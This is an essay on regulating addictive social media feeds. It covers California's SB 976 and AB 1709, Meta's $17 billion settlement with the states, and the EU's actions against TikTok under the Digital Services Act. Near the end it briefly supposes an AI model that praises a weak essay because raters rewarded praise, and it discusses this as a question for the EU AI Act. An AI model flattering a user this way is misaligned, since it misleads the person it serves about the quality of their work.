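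In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that SB 976 stops young people from relying on tools that help them use the internet to its full potential.

The first of Davila's two answers was that the case depends on whether the platforms are expressing anything, but this doesn't address the objection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The post office wasn't expressing anything, but the law still burdened the addressees.

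Davila's second and better answer is that SB 976 removes no posts and still lets minors search for anything or follow anyone. The companies object that search is a poor substitute on a site with 20 billion videos. A teenager confused about their own symptoms, for instance, may not know what to type. Davila compared SB 976 with a law in an earlier case, which cable companies had responded to by taking sexual programmes off the air for two-thirds of the day, and found SB 976's burden much lighter.

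The burden is lighter, but a light burden on protected speech usually calls for intermediate scrutiny rather than none. Applying that test seems the most likely way for the appeals court to disagree with Davila without ruling that every algorithm is speech. California could still win, because the Ninth Circuit has already treated the law as content-neutral and upheld the private-account rule under intermediate scrutiny. But the state would have to show that personalized feeds harm minors and that the ban isn't much broader than necessary. Judges would finally have to consider the evidence Masnick disputes.

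### How far the reasoning reaches

Under Davila's reasoning, a legislature could go well beyond SB 976 and ban optimizing for engagement, for adults as well as children. The Illinois bill's duty to maximize long-term user value might also be permissible, because a predicted survey answer reflects the user's preferences as much as a predicted click does.

The reasoning doesn't extend to a law that requires feeds to favour accuracy or civility. Officials would have to examine a post's content to judge whether it is civil, so the duty would be content-based even if the platform's previous ranking wasn't speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government that may ban a whole category of speech, such as threats and insults likely to start a fight, may not ban only the examples whose message it dislikes. People whose posts were demoted would have their own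 claims.

Legislatures therefore still can't mandate the rankings with the best experimental evidence, which score posts by their content. A state has a much stronger legal position when it only requires platforms to turn personalization off.

#### Adding content standards

A company might try to gain protection by putting its own values into the ranking. Suppose it defines kindness in a written policy, has a model score each post from 0 to 1, and adds the result:

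score = predicted engagement + (0.5 × kindness)

Under Davila's approach, a court could consider the parts of this sum separately. SB 976 still lets the platform rank a minor's feed by kindness, which is the part that expresses the company's values, and removes only the predictions based on the minor's data.

A company would have a stronger case if it made its standard the main factor and used personal data only to choose among the posts that meet it. It could then say that it promotes kindness and tailors the selection to each teenager. Davila accepted that data about an audience can make "an otherwise expressive message more compelling", so this company would have a real argument from *Sorrell*. But if removing the kindness score would move almost no posts, the standard is only nominal.

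A token standard would give a company a little protection under Judge Hinkle's "mixed curation" approach in the Florida case, but it may achieve nothing under Davila's. Either approach rewards a platform for imposing more of its own views on its users, which Florida and Texas passed their laws to prevent.

### The appeal and AB 1709

The three companies appealed. On 21 August Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal, finding that compliance would not cause the companies irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). They then asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). In October the state answered that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (quoted in MediaPost, *California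 To Court*, 2026). The appeal is pending.

Meanwhile the legislature passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill began as a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. In a June letter to a Senate committee, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which had supported SB 976 in court, warned that courts would probably strike down such a ban and set a precedent that could hold back other child-safety laws. Lawmakers changed the bill to ban features instead of accounts, and the Assembly approved the final version 78–0.

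The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) copies most of SB 976's definition of an addictive feed but differs in what it does with it:

| | SB 976 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Can a parent consent? | Yes | No |
| Autoplay | Limits some exceptions | Banned as a feature in its own right |
| Can officials add features? | No general power | Yes, by regulation |

A platform that knowingly breaks AB 1709 faces a penalty of up to $50,000 for each minor affected, so a violation involving 10,000 teenagers could cost $500 million. Platforms must also delete the accounts of under-16s unless they offer them a version without the banned features. A feed of followed accounts in date order remains legal, so EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026) goes too far in arguing that this is still a ban on social media for under-16s. However, platforms may choose not to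 offer such a feed.

Removing parental consent could weaken AB 1709 in court. Nelson noted that families who disagreed with California could opt out of SB 976. Under AB 1709, the state overrules parents who have looked at a feed and approve of it.

AB 1709 also comes closer than SB 976 to regulating an objective. It describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", and lists personalized feeds and autoplay. If the description only explains why the legislature chose those two features, the ban covers every personalized feed. If it is a condition that a feature must meet to be banned, prosecutors must prove what a company intended to maximize, and Google could point to its evidence that YouTube optimizes for long-term satisfaction. The first reading fits the rest of the law better, since the definition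 of an addictive feed has its own detailed exceptions. The drafters could have avoided the question by leaving the description out.

Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* points out that Davila had rejected most of their arguments in August. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the state would become "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". California's laws don't tell platforms which posts to favour, as that description implies, although the power to add features by regulation gives officials more room than SB 976 did. The companies filed in more than one federal court in California, so judges other than Davila may consider whether a feed is speech.

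### Other states and other courts

New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act three months before SB 976. It uses nearly the same definition of an addictive feed and also requires a parent's consent for anyone under 18, but it has no default limit of one hour. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and the attorney general did not propose any until September 2025. Courts in California have therefore been the first to test the definition.

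Courts have ruled differently on similar laws because of small differences in how the laws define the sites they cover. In 2024 a federal judge in Utah blocked a law that made platforms turn off autoplay and endless scrolling for minors, holding that it was content-based because it applied only to sites for social interaction. Nelson rejected the same argument about SB 976, which mentions social media but covers any site that personalizes a feed of users' posts.

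Judge Timothy Brooks blocked Arkansas's 2023 social media law for vagueness, and made the block permanent in March 2025. The law required age checks and parental consent for minors' accounts, and whether it covered a company depended partly on the company's "primary purpose". At a hearing, the state's own expert said that the law covered Snapchat, and the state's lawyer said that it didn't. Nelson saw no problem with the same phrase in California's SB 976, where it appears only in an exception for cloud storage. Brooks later blocked a newer Arkansas rule against addictive design because a company could not know in advance how users would react. California's definition doesn't have this problem, since an engineer can tell whether a feed uses personal data without knowing how any teenager will respond.

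Davila's view conflicts most sharply with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her, and her mother sued. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia read *Moody* to mean that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. TikTok therefore lost the protection of Section 230, which covers only what other people post. If that court is right, Davila is wrong about the First Amendment, but companies would face more lawsuits over what they recommend. Davila's view would give them a stronger claim to protection under Section 230 but a weaker one under the First Amendment.

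The age checks due in January raise a separate problem, because adults will have to prove their age to keep a personalized feed. States can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so the state may block their access, and that checking adults' ages burdens their speech only incidentally.

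Neither Nelson nor Davila relied on *Paxton*, which fits feeds imperfectly. Minors have a right to see most of what a feed would show them, so California can't claim to be only enforcing a limit on material they may not see. The state could defend age checks much more easily if Davila is right that the feed itself is not speech, because an adult who refused the check would lose personalization but could still find every post by searching.

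## Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

The attorneys general of 47 states got Meta to redesign parts of Facebook and Instagram by suing under consumer and privacy laws that don't mention feeds. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial opened. It agreed to limit how long teenagers use its apps, block their access overnight and pay up to about $17 billion. Meanwhile, California is still defending in court the two statutes it passed to change teenagers' feeds.

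### From consumer law to product design

The states sued Meta in October 2023, partly under state consumer protection statutes, which forbid unfair and deceptive business practices. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) summarizes the main allegation, that Meta used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people. The states said Meta had also misled the public about the risks. They also sued under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

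Words like "unfair" are about as vague as "public interest", so the states needed evidence about particular features, and they found some in Meta's internal documents. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reports the allegation that Mark Zuckerberg vetoed a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery, although 21 outside experts consulted by the company had warned of severe effects on adolescents. Another document described using teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications to push retention and engagement". The settlement restricts both the filters and the notifications.

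Section 230 limited the states' case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw it in Oakland along with many private lawsuits, had ruled on the private claims feature by feature in 2023. She let plaintiffs sue over appearance-altering filters, poor parental controls and weak age checks, because a company could fix these without changing how it publishes users' posts. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of overnight blocks or default time limits, and over algorithms that promote addictive use. In 2024 she took a similar approach to the states' unfairness claims, but let the states continue to argue that Meta had deceived the public.

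In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state, which had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026). The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Meta and the multistate group had already been negotiating for well over a year, but the verdicts probably made a settlement more expensive for Meta.

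The trial opened on 18 August with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as a test for the rest. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) still described the deal as a proposal that needed court approval. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, after a hearing at which she pressed the lawyers on its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The resulting consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce, took effect on 27 August. It covers the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas reached a separate agreement, worth over $1 billion, with stricter age checks and the same two-hour limit (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

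### What Meta agreed to

The most detailed account of the terms is PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). For users under 18, Meta must provide:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting messages, settings or videos of at least 22 minutes;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings;
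- muted notifications at night and during school hours, with some exceptions;
- a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and prompts to pause at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use;
- hidden like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- options to turn off autoplay and to switch to a non-personalized feed.

Only a parent can loosen the time limit or reveal the like counts. A teenager can't get another two hours by opening a second account, because Meta must count time on linked accounts together and use phone numbers, email addresses and device identifiers to look for unlinked ones.

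These protections depend on knowing which users are teenagers, and teenagers mistaken for adults could miss them. If Meta uses an outside company's age checks, within a year those checks must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods have looser targets at first. If Meta has not assessed the age of a new user who claims to be an adult within 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager.

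Most terms last ten years, but the time limit and overnight block last only five unless Meta's main rivals accept equivalent duties.

| | Meta alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, and two hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these duties last | Five years | Up to ten years |

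California's announcement describes the stricter limit as one hour, but a teenager who splits time equally between Facebook and Instagram could use them for two hours in total. Rivals can join by signing a binding commitment, by becoming subject to a law with equivalent duties, or by adopting the measures voluntarily and getting an auditor to certify them. They must also accept comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. The company behind a large new social media app could become a fourth whose agreement is necessary, but the definition excludes AI chatbots.

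An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. The auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. If Meta breaks the terms, the states can go back to court. But most of Meta's duties last five years longer than the audits, and violations will be harder for the states to detect during that time.

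### Limits on time, not on ranking

None of the settlement terms PPC Land reports sets or forbids a ranking objective for teenagers' feeds. If a 15-year-old keeps the default feed, Meta may still give comments a weight of 15 and put post A above post B. The settlement limits how long the teenager can spend on a feed ranked this way. The term closest to regulating optimization bans Meta from using data from children under 13 for purposes such as advertising and "algorithmic optimisation". It forbids an input, not an objective, and applies to children who shouldn't have accounts.

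The non-personalized feed is optional and shows posts from accounts the teenager follows, newest first. SB 976 instead requires consent for the personalized feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called the optional feed "a major missed opportunity" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Few people change default settings, the option covers only the home feed, and users tend to dislike chronological order. She would have preferred a feed that users could customize by choosing topics and people.

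Very few users turned on Meta's hidden like counts themselves, which supports her point about defaults. But the settlement also requires Meta to ask teenagers about the feed within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, unless they turn the reminders off. Meta must not favour either answer, and parents can require the chronological feed. These steps should get more teenagers to switch than a buried setting would, but probably far fewer than a default would.

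Time limits are much easier to enforce than a duty about how to rank content. A federal court order has to describe the required conduct in reasonable detail, and a judge will hesitate to hold a company in contempt for breaking an unclear one. A judge can check Meta's logs to see whether the app stopped after two hours. To enforce an order to "maximize user value", a judge would have to decide what users value, how to survey them and whether each change to the ranking weights served that goal.

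The terms become vaguer as they get closer to content. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful posts within six hours, which anyone with the records can check. But it need only "maintain, review, and improve" its existing content protections. Even the filter ban requires judgement, because it covers effects that would take surgery or extreme makeup to achieve but allows ordinary makeup and obvious exaggeration. The states had to send Meta examples to show which effects are banned.

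Meta can therefore obey the settlement and still make its apps as hard as possible to put down during the permitted time. The two-hour daily limit weakens its incentive to do so somewhat, because a more gripping feed adds no minutes that day for someone who would have reached the limit anyway. The incentive is unchanged for a teenager who uses the apps for 40 minutes a day. Meta could also promote long videos, which don't count towards the limit. The settlement bars it from recommending them to a teenager who has just run out of time, but PPC Land describes no such restriction earlier in the day.

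### The payment figures

Officials and Meta announced different totals. PPC Land's figures from the settlement documents explain most of the difference.

| Payment | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments over ten years | 11,657 |
| Instalments that depend on rivals | 5,024 |
| Settlement of separate claims over Facebook data shared with third parties | 459 |
| States' investigation and legal costs | 75 |
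| Total | 17,215 |

Without the legal costs, the total is $17.1 billion and the guaranteed part is $12.1 billion, matching the total and minimum that the states announced. Meta (2026) reported about $18 billion and listed Texas among the participants, so it seems to have added the Texas agreement. Even so, its split between $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional can't be reproduced exactly from the published amounts.

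The states get the conditional money only if all three rivals adopt the time limits and any with annual profits above $10 billion owe the states matching payments. Meta names YouTube and TikTok in its announcement but not Snap, probably because Snap earns far too little to owe anything. Joining on Meta's terms could cost YouTube and TikTok around $5 billion each, which casts doubt on the view of a commentator quoted in Scientific American that they have "every incentive to join" to avoid being sued.

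These conditions suit Meta, which loses fewer teenagers to competitors with the same limits. They also give the states a financial interest in imposing Meta's terms on other companies. A state law can count as a rival's acceptance of those terms, so a legislature that passes a time limit for TikTok may also bring its state closer to another payment from Meta.

### What Meta's consent changes

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement contains speech restrictions that states can't impose directly. In California, for example, the Ninth Circuit struck down SB 976's rule on hiding like counts, and Judge Davila blocked the law's limits on notifications. Meta has now accepted versions of both restrictions in 47 states.

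It could do so because a party to a lawsuit may give up its own rights. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent judgment may go further than a court could have ordered after a trial. The default time limits and overnight block are examples, since Gonzalez Rogers had barred private plaintiffs from suing over their absence. Meta and the states have waived challenges to the judgment's validity, so Meta can't later attack it under the First Amendment. Meta kept the right to contest statutes, and ten weeks later it sued over AB 1709.

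The judge's approval therefore doesn't show that a legislature could enact the same terms. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that the constitutional questions about the settlement are largely closed. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, said that "private parties can do what they want." But attorneys general are public officials, and under *Vullo* they may not coerce a company into restricting speech. The states' best answer is that they sued, and Meta could have fought the suit in front of a judge and jury. The FCC's chairman gave ABC no such opportunity when he threatened it over Jimmy Kimmel.

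Teenagers did not consent to the settlement, and under the *Cleveland* decision, parties also can't give up other people's legal claims in a settlement. A 17-year-old could argue that officials have used a court order to restrict what she may read at 1 a.m. Ruane doubts that users have any legal means of changing the settlement. She also fears that the age checks will increase surveillance of everyone, and that Meta's duty to restrict sexual content could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

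### Regulation by litigation

Critics of regulation by litigation object that it lets lawyers, rather than legislators, write rules for a whole industry. Negotiators agreed on the settlement's two-hour and midnight limits in private, without a vote by any legislature. The judge had to decide only whether the deal was fair, not whether other limits would have been better.

The settlement also gives courts little guidance for later cases. Meta denies all the allegations, and the agreement sets no standard of care and is generally inadmissible in other cases. No court decided whether designing a feed for compulsive use is an unfair business practice, and Zuckerberg never had to testify. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Jackson that she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more of the evidence. Families and school districts still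 have lawsuits against Meta, so some of that evidence may still become public.

The money may not deter a company of Meta's size. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate less than two days of advertising revenue covers a year's guaranteed instalment. The full cost is more substantial, about three months' profit according to Jackson, but Meta can spread it over a decade.

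Defenders can reply that legislation has been slower and has often achieved nothing. The main restrictions in Florida's 2021 law have never taken effect. The settlement gives Meta until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the feed option, and until about the end of February 2027 to make most other product changes. It is too early to know whether teenagers will spend less time online or, as Meta warns, just move to TikTok.

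A lawsuit also gives officials evidence that legislators rarely see. The documents on filters and notifications were good evidence for restricting both. Meta's documents are less useful for justifying the two-hour limit, because the fact that Meta wanted teenagers to spend longer on its apps doesn't show that two hours is the right amount. The settlement requires Meta to support the missing research, partly by sharing data from consenting users with an independent foundation that will study teenagers' well-being.

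## The European Union's duties to assess and reduce risk

The settlement with Meta didn't change how teenagers' feeds are ranked. European officials are now trying to change a feed's ranking, under a law that doesn't specify what a feed should optimize for. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for harms that their services cause and to reduce them. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, provisionally found that TikTok had broken this duty because of how it selects videos for its main feed.

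### What the law requires

The strictest duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates these services and supervises them itself.

Article 27, which also covers many smaller platforms, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some matter more than others. For posts A and B, the platform could say that comments count more than likes, without publishing the weight of 15. Under Article 38, the largest services must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Many offer a chronological feed.

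Articles 34 and 35 can affect the objective itself. At least once a year, a company must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" of its service on matters that include fundamental rights, elections, minors and users' mental well-being, and consider how its recommender system contributes to those effects. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as adapting the recommender system. The company chooses the first remedy and the Commission can later find it inadequate, but neither article forbids the weight of 15 in advance.

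The EU has its own constitutional reason for regulating design rather than content. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's commentary on a newer proposal, explains that member states have traditionally decided what media content is suitable for children, because they control cultural policy. Rules on recommender systems and notifications are largely independent of what a video shows, so the EU can base them on its power to regulate the single market.

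Companies must pay independent auditors to review their compliance every year. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data, and the Commission can make a company explain how its algorithms work. Fines for a breach can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, covering addictive design among other subjects. Two months later it opened another over TikTok Lite, an app whose users in France and Spain earned points for watching and liking videos and could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing its risks. When the Commission threatened to suspend the scheme, TikTok withdrew it, and in August 2024 made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU.

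The case on TikTok's main feed took much longer. On 6 February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the Commission thought a constant supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Its parent, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue but reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. A fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

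A second set of findings, in July, concerned minors' accounts. The third, on 6 November, concerned how the feed ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said the November findings were the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

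Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as diet videos that look harmless one at a time. They examined the tools TikTok offers for escaping a loop of such videos. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission also found that TikTok's "dispersion" methods, meant to break up runs of similar videos, were ineffective.

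Martin also recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes to prevent this repetition but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022. The year-long holdout tests in the Illinois bill could create the same problem, because people in a holdout group go without the safeguard being tested.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can still inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

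#### Explicit and implicit signals

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on implicit signals such as how long they watch. It had already drawn this distinction in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate explicit signals, such as survey answers, from implicit ones, such as scrolling and clicks.

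The distinction is less clear inside a ranking formula. Few users will have answered a survey about post B, so the platform has to predict their answers, and the best evidence may be what they have watched. The 0.60 for "worthwhile" would then estimate an explicit preference from implicit data. A rule against implicit objectives would not affect that estimate, but a rule against implicit inputs would make it less accurate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has asked the Commission to explain how platforms should use such predictions and to require platforms to optimize for long-term user value.

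The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would turn part of the guidelines into binding law. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, reports that Article 10 would make platforms give "priority and primary weight" to stated preferences in recommendations to under-18s. Recommendations based on implicit engagement would be off by default, and platforms would have to evaluate their systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health. This is the closest the EU has come to specifying what recommender systems must optimize for. California's SB 976, by contrast, stops a platform from ranking a minor's feed by the minor's survey answers unless a parent consents.

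"Primary weight" is a poor test if it means the largest number in the formula, because a platform could give that number to a preference that few users ever state, as with X's weight on reports. Regulators would learn more by recalculating the feed without the stated preferences.

### What has changed for users

The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the feeds they offer under Article 38, so the evidence on uptake is indirect. Few people use optional controls, according to Cunningham's workshop, but roughly a quarter of the people in Gauthier's experiment were already using X's chronological feed, which X offers on a tab beside the ranked one. People seem more likely to use an alternative they can see.

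A Dutch court ruled on this problem in October 2025. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a non-profiled feed to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The judge held that this undermined users' freedom to choose and broke the DSA. Meta had two weeks to make the non-profiled option easy to find and to keep it on once a user had chosen it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

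The case was urgent because the Netherlands was about to hold an election. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and national regulators should settle such questions, since separate court rulings could give the same law a different meaning in each country. Private lawsuits do carry that risk, but the Amsterdam judge ruled on a precise duty within weeks, while the Commission took almost two years to reach preliminary findings on the design of TikTok's feed. The order covered only users in the Netherlands and left the profiled feed as the default for people who had made no choice.

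#### Risk reports and audits

Outsiders have learned less about ranking from the risk assessments than they might expect from the law. Platforms finished the first assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed them complained that they contained little data and focused on what users post, with much less about how design and recommender systems contribute to harm.

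*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows in detail that TikTok's 2025 report has similar weaknesses. TikTok acknowledged that recommendations could narrow what people see and that repeated viewing could harm them even when every video followed TikTok's rules. But it gave a single set of ratings, medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, to a broad category of "online engagement risks" that also includes dangerous challenges. Readers therefore can't tell how much of either rating came from the recommender system.

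TikTok partly justified the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion, its main safeguard against repetition, applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. As Isola points out, removal figures therefore can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. A useful report would give the share of users who see, say, ten such videos in an hour, with and without dispersion.

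Audits have not filled the gap. An auditor can easily confirm that a company completed a risk assessment, but the DSA doesn't define how much harm can remain for a safeguard to count as effective. The overall opinion is negative if the company fails a single duty, so a company can get the same opinion for a late document as for a dangerous feed. In the first round, some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, including some of the most important ones.

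Researchers could do some of this work, but they could not apply for internal data under the DSA until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Two months later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. It was the first fine under the DSA, and none of the breaches concerned how X ranks posts.

So far, the DSA's clearest effects on what people receive have come from specific demands, such as withdrawing TikTok Lite's rewards. Cobbe (2022), in *Regulating Recommending*, predicted this when the law was still a proposal and dismissed its risk assessments as "lukewarm". Cobbe wanted chronological feeds by default and a duty to put other priorities ahead of engagement. The November findings, however, suggest that Articles 34 and 35 can be used against an engagement objective, though only after a long investigation of one company.

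### Speech and media freedom in Europe

European courts would approach Judge Davila's question about feeds differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as protecting health or the rights of others. A court can therefore accept that a rule about feeds restricts expression and still uphold it if the restriction is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives similar protection.

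This approach allows duties that the First Amendment probably would not. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation where a television station had lost its licence after repeatedly favouring one political party in its news. The court reasoned that the state may require balance in broadcast news to protect pluralism, provided that the regulator is independent and courts can review its decisions. In *Moody*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court rejected balance as a reason to regulate platforms' speech.

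Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform under the DSA, arguing among other things that having to offer recommendations without profiling restricted its freedom of expression. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the challenge, holding that consumer protection justified the interference. A platform that had to change how it ranks political videos would have a better argument, because European courts protect political debate more strongly than commercial expression such as Amazon's product recommendations.

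News organizations have an even stronger claim. Eskens (2022), in *Regulating News Recommender Systems in Light of the Rule of Law*, argues that a law on how news outlets recommend their own articles would interfere directly with media freedom, because selecting and presenting news is editorial work. On this view, social media companies lack that freedom because they pass on news that others produce. Eskens would have the state fund trustworthy news media instead of regulating the recommender systems of bad ones, and would let readers and the profession decide which outlets are irresponsible.

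The Moldovan case shows that media freedom permits some duties about selection, at least for broadcasters. Eskens's argument is stronger for newspapers and their websites. But a government that funds trustworthy outlets also has to decide which ones qualify, so subsidies need the same protection from political favouritism as licences.

### Assistants and the next round of laws

The DSA fits AI assistants less well because it regulates services that carry or find other people's information. ChatGPT's search feature comes closest to falling within its scope. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a written answer with links. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, above the threshold of 45 million.

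The strictest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service that has crossed the threshold. The Commission began assessing ChatGPT after OpenAI published the figure. The search feature seems to meet the definition, but a conversation without a search does not. A designation limited to search would therefore exclude much of what people use an assistant for, even though the same model may write both kinds of answer.

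The EU's AI Act covers those conversations. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age or disability. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

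These conditions would cover an assistant that tricked a user into a ruinous investment, but not most sycophancy. If an assistant praises a weak essay because raters liked praise, the user may be misled, but a regulator would struggle to prove purposeful manipulation or significant harm. The AI Act bans an extreme result of optimizing for approval but does not regulate the objective itself. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the KIDS Act would add design duties for AI companions and general chatbots, which regulators would enforce through the AI Act's supervisory system.

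On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law for all kinds of online businesses. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would "add an off switch for addictive features". If autoplay and infinite scroll stay on by default, experience with hidden like counts suggests that few people will turn them off.

The proposal would also ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. It would let the Commission itself investigate some large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of turnover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission could add to a list of forbidden designs without a new law, and that this will raise the question of which decisions only the legislature may make. Neither this proposal nor the KIDS Act can take effect until the European Parliament and the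 Council, which represents national governments, agree on it.

### How much discretion should the Commission have?

The DSA uses terms such as "civic discourse" and "mental well-being" that could justify action against almost any feed. The Commission interprets these terms, investigates companies and fines them. It is also a political institution whose members depend on the support of governments and the European Parliament, so it is less independent than a court or a specialist regulator.

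In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton warned about the spread of harmful content and mentioned the open proceedings against X. The Commission said its president had not approved the letter's timing or wording. No penalty followed, but the letter was the kind of "regulation by raised eyebrow" that American broadcasters knew well.

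The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that the Commission may use Articles 34 and 35 to demand content-neutral changes to design, but that only a legislature may decide that particular lawful speech is harmful enough to restrict. Otherwise, he says, officials could use a general duty to reduce risk to write speech rules that no parliament had voted for.

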